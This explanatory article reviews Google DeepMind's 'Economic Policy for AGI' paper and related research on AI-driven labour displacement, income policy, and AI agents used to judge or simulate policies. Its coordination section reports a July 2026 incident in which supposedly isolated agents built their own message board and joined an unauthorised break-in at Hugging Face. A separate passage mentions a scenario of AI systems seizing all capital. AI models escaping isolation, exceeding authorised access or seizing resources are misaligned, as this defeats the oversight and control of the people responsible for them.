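# Google DeepMind's "Economic Policy for AGI"

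## What Google DeepMind published and what it argues

*Economic Policy for AGI* is a research paper that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in November 2026. It concerns what governments should do about jobs and incomes if artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes over much of the work people are now paid to do. AGI here means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Economic Policy for AGI* compares twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies, using several AI agents to assess them, and favours a negative income tax, which is a payment to people with low incomes that shrinks by a fixed fraction of each unit they earn. It proposes supporting this tax with industrial policy, which is government action to steer investment and jobs towards chosen sectors, places or technologies.

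A second text has the same title. *Economic Policy for AGI* by Jacobs and Imas (2026), both economists at Google DeepMind, is an essay that evaluates eleven policies. It was published on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a publishing platform that the laboratory launched in September 2026. Below, "the paper" refers to the work on twenty-four policies, and "the essay" refers to the text by Jacobs and Imas.

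### From job loss to a negative income tax

"Economic Policy for AGI" begins with the possibility of "profound, structural displacement of human labour" as AGI development accelerates. The abstract gives no date or probability for this.

When a supermarket closes, a cashier might spend six weeks out of work before starting at another one. Economists call this a frictional loss, because the jobs still exist and the damage is limited to the time it takes to move between them. A translator of instruction manuals whose clients have all switched to AI can't solve the problem by applying to other agencies, because they have lost the same clients. This is structural displacement, a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. Retraining, the usual advice, works only if the next occupation is safe. A translator who studies bookkeeping gains nothing if AI takes over bookkeeping during the course.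 Earlier machines mostly replaced people at particular tasks, which left other work to move to. AGI, by definition, could do most cognitive tasks, so it may leave few safe occupations.

The authors conclude from this possibility that governments need to re-examine their "macroeconomic stabilisers" and "redistributive frameworks" in advance. An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that supports spending in a downturn without a new decision by government. For example, a worker might earn 3,000 a month, pay 600 in income tax and take home 2,400. If the worker loses the job, the tax bill drops to zero and an unemployment benefit of 1,500 begins. The household bears 900 of the 3,000 in lost earnings, and the state absorbs the other 2,100. Local shops then lose far less custom than they otherwise would, which protects other people's jobs.

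Redistribution is the broader term, covering any use of taxes, payments or public services to move resources from some people to others. For example, a pension supplement for the poorest retirees is redistribution whether or not there is a recession.

The abstract does not explain why structural displacement would strain these arrangements, but the reason is simple. The state can absorb 2,100 a month for the worker above because it expects to do so only briefly. Most American states, for instance, stop paying ordinary unemployment insurance after about six months. If the worker finds no new job, either the benefit ends and the household bears the full loss, or the state keeps paying the benefit without recovering the income tax that helped to fund it. Several million such workers would leave a significant gap in the state's budget.

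The labour share could also fall without this showing up in unemployment figures. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers, as opposed to owners of capital such as machines, buildings, software and company shares. If an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 per cent. If AI then doubles output to 200 while total pay stays at 60, the labour share halves to 30 per cent, even if nobody loses a job. The income of capital owners rises from 40 to 140, and a government that relies on taxing wages collects no more than before from an economy twice the size. Trammell and Ho argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a much larger capital share would tend to widen inequality greatly, even if many well-paid jobs survive. Where jobs do disappear, they worry most about people who enter the transition with little saved, because they would be left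 with neither wages nor assets.

*Economic Policy for AGI* compares its twenty-four policies across a range of futures. At the mild end are frictional shocks like the cashier's. At the far end is a "theoretical post-labour asymptote", a limit the economy could approach but never reach, where human work earns almost none of national income. Total pay could still be high, since workers who received 1 per cent of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would together earn as much as today's entire output. Whether anything like that would happen is a separate question. The range is deliberately wide because a policy that suits one end may be useless or ruinous at the other. Job-search advice helps the cashier but would do nothing in a post-labour economy. A state income large enough to replace all wages makes little sense if most people who lose a job are out of work for only six weeks.

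"Economic Policy for AGI" recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, meaning one that falls least short of the best available option, whichever future arrives. Its main policy is the negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. The strategy aims to secure consumer welfare and to "democratise the gains of technological progress". Keeping up people's purchasing power could achieve the first aim, but the second requires more, because a household can have enough to live on while its share of a fast-growing economy shrinks every year.

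### The policies under comparison

"Economic Policy for AGI" sorts its interventions under three broad headings.

- **Labour.** These measures change how many jobs there are, what they pay or who is able to do them. A wage subsidy and a retraining scheme are both of this kind.
- **Welfare.** These measures give households money or services. Universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment of the same size to everyone, is probably the best known.
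- **Taxation.** These measures settle who funds the state, and they can also change what firms find profitable. A tax on capital income or on the use of AI would belong here.

In the abstract, the authors name only two policies, the negative income tax and targeted industrial policy. Both are textbook examples, and neither fits neatly under one heading. A negative income tax works like a welfare payment for those who receive it, but the amount depends on earnings, so the tax office is the natural body to run it. Industrial policy fits best under labour when it is meant to create demand for workers, although the money often goes to firms first.

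Jacobs and Imas judge their eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility and implementation, and durability across scenarios. A policy can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a generous state payment may protect a household's spending but leave it dependent on whichever government sets the amount next year, improving welfare while arguably reducing agency. Feasibility affects both, because a scheme that no tax authority can administer protects nobody. The essay's durability criterion is its closest match to the paper's range of futures. Both texts are concerned with avoiding policies that work only if one forecast about AI turns out right.

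The essay's and the paper's conclusions are harder to compare. In the essay's summary, Jacobs and Imas offer "a roadmap for managing the transition" and say that society has the capacity and tools to shape its economic course, but they don't single out a policy. The paper recommends a negative income tax as an anchor, and the title alone doesn't justify attributing that recommendation to the essay.

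### Dates and authorship

The essay's web page is dated 9 July 2026, almost ten weeks before the institute launched. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported the launch on 16 September and listed economic policy for AGI among the subjects of the inaugural publications. The page for another launch essay, Cave's (2026) *Principles for a New Utopianism*, also has a date before the launch, 4 September. Staff probably created the pages in advance and the website kept the creation dates, so 16 September is the better date for the essay's public release. The paper's page was online by 10 November, about eight weeks later.

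The paper may be an expanded version of the essay, but the order of release does not establish this, because an academic paper can exist in draft for months before its popular summary appears. Jacobs and Imas are named on the essay, and the shared title does not show that they also wrote the paper.

The DeepMind Institute describes its pieces, including this essay, as conversation starters that reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the institute. Its directors are Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist; Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chair; and James Manyika, who leads research at Google. They wrote in their launch essay that contributors "will not always agree".

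Google DeepMind lists the paper among its own research publications, not on the institute's website, so the institute's disclaimer does not cover it. The abstract has no disclaimer, and its "we advocate" is firmer than anything in the essay's summary. Still, listing a research paper does not mean the company has adopted its recommendations, any more than a university adopts the proposals of its economics department. The safest reading is that "we" means the researchers. Neither text commits Google to campaign for a negative income tax or to fund one.

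The institute also uses a stricter definition of AGI than the one given above. Its launch essay reserves the term for a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The directors concede that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but expect those gaps to close soon. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Under this definition, a system could lack several of the brain's abilities and still take all of the translator's work, so a government that waited for AGI to be declared could respond well after serious displacement had begun.

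### Why an AI laboratory employs economists

Google DeepMind's interest in the subject predates both texts. It was advertising for a senior AI economist in November 2025, and by January 2026 it wanted a Chief AGI Economist in London, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). The advertisement asked for somebody to look past near-term productivity gains to "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources". Part of the job was to build economic simulations, including agent-based models, in which simulated households and firms follow rules and the researcher watches what their interactions produce. (The paper's multi-agent evaluation is something else, since there the AI agents act as judges of policies rather than as inhabitants of a model economy.)

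Alex Imas is now Google DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics, and Jacobs is an economist and research scientist there. In a note of 5 November 2026, Imas described joining to develop a research programme on the economics of AGI, and called a project with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg the first in a series from the group. That project, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) in *The Economics of Intelligence*, approaches AGI through thresholds based on how far AI transforms the economy instead of on a comparison with the brain.

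Imas summarised the main idea as follows. AI agents have improved exponentially while the wider economy looks almost unchanged, partly because people have wrongly focused on single agents working alone. For firms competing with one another, it matters both whether agents are competent at individual skills and whether they can coordinate. Coordination could have the larger visible effects. The cost of coordinating many people limits how big a firm can profitably grow, a limit Imas calls the "Coasian ceiling" after the economist Ronald Coase. Agents that cooperate well enough could let firms grow past this limit.

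The project's findings include a prediction by Imas and colleagues that AI will affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. If the translator's clients stay but pay half the old rate, the translator is still employed and so gets nothing from ordinary unemployment insurance, which covers job loss. A payment tied to income would respond at once. If the wage prediction is right, it favours income-tested support over support that begins when someone loses their job, at least in the early years.

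All of this research comes from a company with a stake in its conclusions. Google DeepMind builds the technology whose effects its economists study, and the January advertisement stated that the Chief AGI Economist's work would "inform GDM's strategy". Google would gain if the public came to see the disruption as manageable. It would also probably have to pay any new tax on AI or on capital, and it might benefit from industrial policy that favoured technology firms. These interests don't show that the paper is biased, but they suggest looking most closely at how its proposals would be funded. In its abstract, "Economic Policy for AGI" recommends a way of paying money out and a programme of industrial support. The paper also assesses taxation measures, but the abstract does not say which tax should raise the money.

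Other AI companies are in the same position, and at least one has been fairly open about it. Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors, writes in its policy proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that it takes "no satisfaction in contributing to" the economic problems ahead. It says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, including kinds that private firms do not traditionally finance. It announces two investments totalling $350 million, including $200 million for research, some of which will go to large trials of promising public policies. Such a sum can pay for good experiments, but a permanent income payment for a whole country would cost many times more every year and would have to be funded through taxes.

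## How far AI could displace human labour

The paper's abstract names no points between mild frictional shocks and the post-labour asymptote. One way to fill in the middle is to ask where displaced workers can go. After a frictional shock, a displaced cashier moves to another supermarket. Further along, a whole occupation disappears and its workers have to learn a new one. They lose time and probably some pay, but demand for human work stays about the same. Displacement becomes structural when AI takes over tasks faster than new ones appear, a process whose limit is the post-labour asymptote. People who leave one occupation then crowd into the others and push down pay there, so even workers whose tasks AI cannot do are worse off.

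*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies part of this range for the years 2026 to 2030. In its model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, effects that few people would notice. Under extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

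The economy in the extreme scenario is also growing by 15 per cent a year. Once output has grown by a third, 45 per cent of it is worth as much as 60 per cent of the old total. Workers as a group could therefore come through without losing income, even though the unemployed fifth had lost most of theirs. And this is still a long way from the asymptote. (The Anthropic Institute published the model, and Anthropic has separate policy plans for 10 per cent unemployment.)

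### Whether AI complements or replaces people

Where an economy lands depends mostly on whether AI makes human work more valuable or stands in for it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build this into a model in which cognitive work is a mix of human input, H, and AI input, AI. It implies that people receive the following share of the income from cognitive work:

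βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω)

Here β is the weight given to human work. The most important term, ω (omega), measures how easily AI work and human work can replace each other. At ω = 1, a unit of AI work can always replace a fixed amount of human work. When ω is below zero, both are needed, just as driving requires both a driver and a car.

Suppose β is 0.5, H stays at 1, and AI grows from 1 to 100. If ω is 0.5, AI^ω rises to 10, and people's share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 9 per cent. If ω is −0.5, AI^ω falls to 0.1, and their share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent.

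| AI input | People's share if ω = 0.5 | People's share if ω = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 9% | 91% |

Workers' earnings can be similar even when their shares of output differ widely. In the same example, total cognitive output grows from 1 to about 30 when ω is 0.5, but only to about 3.3 when ω is −0.5. If the price of that output stays constant, workers' earnings rise from 0.5 to 2.75 in the first case and to 3.0 in the second. In the first case, however, the owners of AI earn ten times as much as all the workers together.

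Assuming a constant price is generous, though. Cognitive work needs physical capital such as machines, buildings and computer chips, and Growiec and colleagues treat the two as complements. If cognitive output grows thirtyfold and physical capital doesn't keep up, each unit of cognitive output is worth much less, and wages can fall outright.

Growiec and colleagues describe three main scenarios.

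- **AI as a tool.** AI needs human direction indefinitely, so ω stays below zero. AI's share of income rises at first and then shrinks towards zero, because AI becomes abundant while people's time does not. Inequality rises and then returns to roughly its earlier level.
- **Partial automation.** AI fully automates some essential tasks, while others still need a person. Workers move into the tasks that remain. As automated goods get cheaper, spending shifts towards whatever still takes human time, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. In the long run the income shares are the same as when AI is a tool, but output gets a bigger lift on the way and the rise in inequality may last longer.
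- **Transformative AI.** Machines can do every economically valuable task better than people, which is a stricter condition than AGI as defined here. People's share of income tends to zero. Oddly, so does the share of AI software, since anyone with the hardware can run more copies. Income flows to the owners of compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), robots and other physical capital, which is why the authors look to capital ownership for remedies.

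(In two further scenarios, AI systems themselves come to control capital. In the worse one they seize all of it, and human tax policy no longer matters.)

The good outcome under partial automation depends on workers moving into the remaining tasks. The model assumes they do, but leaves out how long the move takes and which workers fail to make it. The outcome also requires some essential tasks to stay permanently beyond AI's abilities. If AI kept taking them over one by one, the economy might look like partial automation for years, with pay rising in the surviving occupations, while still moving towards the third scenario. Manual workers could do well for a time in that case, because Growiec and colleagues think manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work.

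The first scenario has some historical support. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabłońska, which found that human cognitive work and digital software have complemented each other over recent decades. But software such as spreadsheets could not do an accountant's whole job without a human operator. AI agents may not need one, so the finding is little evidence of how they will affect human work.

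### Steady wages and a vanishing labour share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, asks what happens to pay once compute can do all economically valuable work. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without it, and supplementary if growth can. Generating electricity might be a bottleneck, for example, and live theatre supplementary. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people.

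Wages in this economy settle above zero, at the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. Employers won't pay more than that, because they could use compute instead, and they can't pay much less, because a rival would offer the worker more.

Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to do everything the workforce does. If the economy has 100 units of compute, people produce half of all output and receive half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they receive 1 per cent. Total output is fifty times as large in the second case, but people's pay is the same because each hour of their work still saves the same amount of compute. This example uses the earlier formula with ω equal to 1.

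Pay will hold up in practice only if compute remains valuable in its other uses. In Restrepo's model it does, because output keeps growing in proportion to compute. If demand ran out, or if some other resource became scarce, an extra unit of compute would earn little, and so would the worker it could replace. Even a wage that held steady when measured in compute could buy less heating and housing, because data centres compete with households for electricity and land.

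A harder condition is that people must do work that machines need a lot of compute to reproduce. An AI model can translate an instruction manual with very little compute, so the wage for translating it would be close to nothing. The translator would have to find work that takes much more compute to keep a decent income, and not everyone will be able to do this. Restrepo's result also describes long-run wages, and wages could fall well below that level before they reach it.

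Average pay can also be a misleading measure of how workers are doing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labour income can shrink through job losses while average income in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. If ten workers earn 100 each, and six lose their jobs while the other four get a raise to 120, the average wage rises by 20 per cent but total pay falls from 1,000 to 480.

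### Competence and coordination

The models above measure AI by how much work it can do. In *Organizing Intelligence*, the working paper behind their essay on the economics of intelligence, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) separately model how well each agent does a task (competence) and how well agents work together (coordination).

They illustrate this with a model economy of fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at helping others cooperate. Firms need both skills, and a low score in either sharply reduces the combined score, so a coder working alone gets 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers gets 5. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, describes a test of the same idea on 100 people across six subjects, in which pairs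 with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs.

The next case adds an AI whose competence and coordination only match those of the average person working alone. Teams of specialists can still beat it, and all fourteen people keep their jobs, but pay falls by 30 per cent for the specialists and 46 per cent for the coordinators. This happens because firms can copy the AI for the cost of the compute, and the extra output pushes down the price of what everyone sells. The prediction that wages will change before employment does is based on this result.

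If the AI's competence then rises above any human's but its coordination does not change, specialists' pay falls to less than a tenth of its original level. The coordinators now earn more than the specialists, despite having the lowest individual scores in the economy, because highly capable AI agents that cooperate badly need someone to organise them.

Better coordination lets firms grow larger, because meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims use up less of the gain from dividing the work. In the example, a firm's best size is 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination of its members. The best size is six at 0.75, the specialists' own score, and 174 at 0.99. At 1 there is no limit. Past that point, a single giant AI firm takes over any market big enough to absorb its output. Some of the coordinators lose their jobs, because AI no longer needs their help. The specialists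 keep theirs by serving a smaller market. They can do this even when AI outperforms them at everything, as long as they are cheap enough. Imas and colleagues limit that result to AI that has only just passed the threshold.

Whether wages fall before jobs disappear depends on how low pay can go. In the example, people accept any job that pays more than 0.25, which is what they would have without one. When Imas and colleagues look at how displacement unfolds over time, they raise this figure to 1, and wages no longer fall first. In one case, specialists' jobs in a mixed firm gradually fall to zero as AI grows more competent, while their pay stays at the minimum throughout. In the other, AI-only firms become cheaper than human firms once AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs and their pay premium at the same moment.

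Real economies have many wage floors, such as minimum wages, union agreements and benefits that stop when someone takes a job. Each could cause some of the losses from AI to come as lost jobs instead of lower pay. We might therefore expect the first effect of AI to be lower pay for freelance translators, but less hiring at a unionised public agency.

Imas and colleagues present all this as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts. They cite tests from 2025 as evidence that AI still coordinates badly. Teams of AI agents in those tests failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or failed to check results.

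More recent evidence is mixed. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up their own message board, and 700 of them joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues count the incident as a breakdown because the agents had abandoned their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents also worked together without being asked, so the coordination threshold may be closer than the 2025 tests suggest.

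### What could speed up or slow down automation

Companies might automate faster than is good even for themselves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that workers are also customers. Suppose a company saves 10 by replacing a worker, and the worker's lost spending costs ten similar companies 40 between them. The company that replaced the worker bears only 4 of that loss, so it gains 6 while its rivals lose 36. Every company faces the same choice, so they all automate and can all end up poorer. Even if they foresee this, they may be unable to stop, because any company that holds back loses the saving and still suffers from its rivals' cuts. The argument assumes that nothing, such as a new job, quickly replaces the lost wages.

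Lost wages could also slow automation by reducing workers' savings, which fund part of the investment it needs. Edhan and Hellman show that very rapid automation could undermine its own funding in this way. This constraint ends at what they call breakaway, when the owners of machines and AI save enough out of their own income to pay for further automation. Large technology companies with high profits may already be able to do this individually, but breakaway concerns the economy as a whole.

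### The labour market in late 2026

So far, the headline figures look ordinary. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put US unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November. Hiring had stalled, but a loss of 6,000 jobs is well within the margin of error for a country that size.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also few. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), or about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so the AI boom may have created more jobs than companies say it has eliminated. But these construction jobs do little for customer service agents who lack the skills to do them, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

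The rise in layoffs attributed to AI is more worrying than the total. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that employers cited AI for roughly 55,000 of more than a million job cuts announced in 2025, or about one in twenty. In the first nine months of 2026 the share was about one in five, and AI had become the reason employers cited most. But companies choose which reasons to announce. A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it efficient, and another may replace people with AI and call it restructuring. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

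Layoff counts also miss people whom firms never hire. 新智元 reports that entry-level employment fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent in the occupations AI affects most, and starting pay by 4.2 per cent, while senior staff held steady or gained. Its report doesn't name the studies behind these numbers, so they deserve some caution, but the pattern fits a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, that early effects fall disproportionately on entry-level workers.

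The labour share is harder to interpret. Korinek and colleagues start their projections from a US labour share of 60 per cent, so a fall of several percentage points by about 2028 would suggest that something like their extreme scenario was under way. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues that found AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. This is some evidence that the mechanism is real, but not that its effect is large.

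None of this refutes the premise of "Economic Policy for AGI". Growiec and colleagues note that productivity often dips after a new technology arrives, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. If wages do move first, we should expect low unemployment in the early stages. We should also expect it if AI never displaces many people, so we can't yet use the unemployment rate to tell the two cases apart.

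Forecasts of broad automation vary widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) said 2047. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The public expects milder change in the near term. Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults, whose median answers implied that by 2030 AI would raise GDP by 8 per cent and reduce cognitive employment by 4 per cent.

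There is some reason to think the later dates are too late. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had missed by the most. But his examples include benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, which don't measure jobs. Firms need time to change how they work, and some customers will want a human even when AI is better. Forecasters could therefore underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate how quickly it displaces people.

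### How to tell structural from frictional loss

A rise in unemployment alone would not show which kind of loss was happening. Tracking what happens to people after they lose their jobs, and in the occupations they try to enter, would help more.

| Observation | If the loss is frictional | If the loss is structural |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of work | Weeks or a few months | Long, with many people giving up the search |
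| Pay in the next job | Close to the old pay, or soon recovers | Lower, and stays lower |
| Vacancies in other occupations | Plentiful | Fall even while output grows |
| Pay for work AI can't do | Steady or rising | Falls as displaced workers arrive |
| Labour share | Little lasting change | Falls for years |

An ordinary recession can temporarily produce several signs of structural unemployment, such as longer spells out of work and fewer vacancies across the economy. But output and profits usually fall in a recession too. If vacancies fell sharply while output grew quickly, a recession would be a poor explanation.

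Pay for work that AI can't do is probably the most useful of these signs. Growiec and colleagues expect it to rise under partial automation, because such work becomes the scarce input. If electricians' and nurses' pay rose while office pay stagnated, it would suggest that displaced workers still had jobs to move into, and that the main problem was getting them into those jobs. If electricians' pay began to fall too as former office workers finished their training, retraining would no longer help much.

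The unemployment rate could miss a structural loss of jobs, because it counts only people who are looking for work as unemployed. A 58-year-old translator who stops looking and lives on savings is not counted, nor is a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring. The share of working-age adults who have a job would reflect both cases.

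## How AI agents were used to compare the policies

A government has to choose its policies before it knows whether job losses are frictional or structural. "Economic Policy for AGI" therefore assesses policies against the whole range of futures. Its abstract calls the method an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology", and "automated" suggests little human involvement.

The abstract doesn't name the models or describe the agents' roles, the evidence they saw, what they scored, how those scores became a recommendation, or any human review. Abstracts rarely have room for such details, so their absence doesn't mean the researchers skipped a step. But each of these choices can change which policy ranks highest.

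### How a panel of AI judges works

Suppose researchers want a panel of AI agents to rate a wage subsidy, under which the state pays part of a worker's wage. They first choose one or more AI models and write instructions for each agent. One agent might argue for the subsidy, another might look for flaws, and a third might read both arguments and give a score. Or each agent might score the subsidy separately, with instructions to reason like a labour economist or a tax official, for example. A debate is better at exposing weak arguments, but one persuasive agent can sway the verdict. Separate scoring avoids that, although the labour economist and the tax official may be the same model with a different opening paragraph in its instructions.

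The researchers also decide what the agents read. Without documents, an agent relies on what its model learned in training, which will be a lot about wage subsidies and very little about taxes on AI use. Giving every agent the same research summary narrows this gap, but whoever writes the summary has a large influence on the scores.

When the agents then score the policies, an instruction to rate "the effect on welfare from 1 to 10" doesn't specify whose welfare counts or over how many years. If the subsidy gets 8 for a mild shock and 2 for a post-labour economy, the researchers need a rule for combining the two scores. A plain average of 5 treats both futures as equally likely, which few people believe. Averaging across agents can also hide disagreement. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same average as 1, 5 and 9, but in the second case somebody should read the agents' reasons before using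 the average.

Human reviewers can do this reading. They can also look up the studies the agents cite, since language models sometimes invent references, and ask specialists to rate a few policies without seeing the agents' scores.

The main advantage of a panel of AI agents is breadth. Rating twenty-four policies on four criteria in five futures requires 480 scores. An economist who spent five minutes on each score would need a full working week, and few economists know the research on both wage subsidies and AI taxes. The panel could finish in an afternoon and apply the same instructions to every policy. The drawback is that all the scores look equally reliable, even though a 7 for wage subsidies reflects decades of research and a 7 for some taxes would be for a policy that no country has tried.

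### The essay's four criteria

Jacobs and Imas evaluate their eleven policies one criterion at a time. The paper's abstract doesn't mention the four criteria, so the AI agents may have scored something else. The criteria, in their ordinary sense, cover the following questions.

- **Agency and democratic empowerment:** how much control people have over their own lives, and how much say they have over the institutions that run the economy.
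- **Welfare and resilience:** how well people live, and how well their living standards survive a shock.
- **Feasibility and implementation:** whether a government could pass the policy, pay for it and run it.
- **Durability across scenarios:** whether the policy would still make sense if AI displaced far more or far fewer workers than expected.

A generous universal basic income could do well on welfare but badly on agency. Trammell and Ho point out that it gives people very little control over the capital that produces the income. Citizens can only vote for politicians, who can then tax and regulate the firms.

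This matters more if human work loses its value. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that people living on a state payment would have no work to withhold. On this view, democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could strike if ignored. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, above all the elderly. A low agency score for basic income therefore depends partly on a political forecast.

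The score for "agency and democratic empowerment" combines two things that can move in opposite directions. A translator with a guaranteed income has more personal freedom because she can turn down a badly paid job, but she may also have less political influence than before. Judges have to weigh one against the other to give a single score, and two careful judges could reasonably give the same policy a 3 and an 8.

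The scoring may also double count some qualities. For example, a payment that rises automatically in a crisis makes households more resilient and works in a wider range of futures, so the automatic rise could earn credit under both welfare and durability.

Anyone who combines the criteria has to decide how much each one matters. The invented scores below compare a regular cash payment with a scheme that gives everyone a stake in income-producing assets.

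| Invented scores out of 10 | Cash payment | Capital stake |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4 | 9 |
| Welfare | 9 | 5 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 4 |
| Durability | 6 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | **6.75** | 6.5 |
| Average if agency counts double | 6.2 | **7.0** |

The cash payment comes out ahead when the four criteria have equal weight, but falls behind once agency's weight rises from 25 to 29 per cent and the other three share the rest equally. Economic evidence can't show which weights are right, because any weighting, including an equal one, expresses what people value.

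Small differences between scores deserve the same suspicion. Taking a single point off the cash payment's welfare score would produce a tie.

### Simulated economies

AI agents can judge a policy or act under it in a simulated economy. An agent judging the wage subsidy might predict that employers will keep part of the money by offering lower pay. In a simulation, agents acting as employers offer lower pay if the assumed rules make that profitable, and the researcher measures how much pay falls.

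*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from Salesforce Research, is an early example. Its simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. They differ in skill and starting position, and begin with no knowledge of economics or their world. Each learns through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, which actions benefit it most. A separate AI planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, using the same rates for all workers, and learns which rates best balance equality and productivity. Training the workers and the planner together is difficult because each keeps adapting to the other.

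The planner's taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent compared with the Saez framework, a standard method in economics for deriving tax rates from how strongly people's earnings respond to them. The planner set a higher top rate and larger net subsidies for people on low incomes. The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods, which nobody had programmed them to do. A panel of agents judging the policy might have predicted this, but only if one of them had thought of it.

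Zheng and colleagues then tested the taxes on paid human participants recruited online. The planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez framework on equality and productivity, and better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. This is encouraging for a tax system designed in a simple simulation. But the 16 per cent advantage did not carry over to real people, which is a good reason to be careful with any policy ranking that comes only from simulations.

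*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) is much closer to the subject of the Google DeepMind paper. It models households, firms, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment by one group is a receipt for another, so money can't appear from nowhere. Some workers do routine jobs alongside robots, and others do cognitive jobs alongside AI. The AI's owner may be domestic, as in the United States, or foreign, as Wossnig assumes for the United Kingdom.

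The main result is that when a country imports its AI, much of the lasting profit goes abroad as licence fees, which taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely miss. The country can reach this profit by taxing AI revenue where it arises, or by taxing the fees as they cross the border.

Wossnig's households follow formulas, many of which come from earlier research, whereas Zheng's workers learn. Under a wealth tax at rate τ, for instance, declared wealth shrinks to (1 − τ)^0.75 of its former level, so a 2 per cent tax reduces it by about 1.5 per cent. Households also move wealth abroad, up to a target of 2 per cent of their equity for each percentage point of tax, so a 2 per cent tax would eventually send 4 per cent offshore.

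A sceptic who thinks rich people would move more than that can change the number and run the model again. The first version of the model did not include such reactions to a wealth tax, and Wossnig added them in response to criticism. A comparable assumption is much harder to find in a panel of judges. An agent's score may depend on an assumption that rich people will leave, even if the agent never writes this down, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the score.

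But a simulation can test only what its rules allow. In Wossnig's model, the economy always produces as much as it can, so lost wages never cause a slump. This means the model can't test whether an automatic stabiliser such as a negative income tax would prevent a slump, which is one of the main things a government would want to know about that policy. A panel of judges can consider the question, though its answer may be unreliable.

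### Combining the two methods

Researchers have begun to let AI agents consult a simulation before they choose a policy. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes how such a simulation, or "economic world model", would run. In each cycle, AI agents look at the state of the economy and choose what to do. Software checks that their choices are possible, for example that a household isn't spending money it doesn't have. Other software carries out the choices, adds up the results and publishes the new state of the economy. The agents then update their beliefs and strategies for the next cycle.

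The proposal also includes a training loop in which agents practise in the simulation and the improved agents then replace the ones inside it. This could make the simulated economy steadily more useful, but "improved" can mean either more capable or more like real people. For example, a simulated household that always finds the cheapest mortgage is more capable than most real households, so it is a worse guide to how they will behave.

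*Economic World Model* (2026) tests whether a simulation changes an agent's choices. A language-model agent set tax and pension policies either directly or after simulating several candidate policies. When the goal was to raise GDP and there was no epidemic, the agent with the simulation generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes. After-tax income rose from 2015, labour input and GDP increased, and consumption rose later, in 2017.

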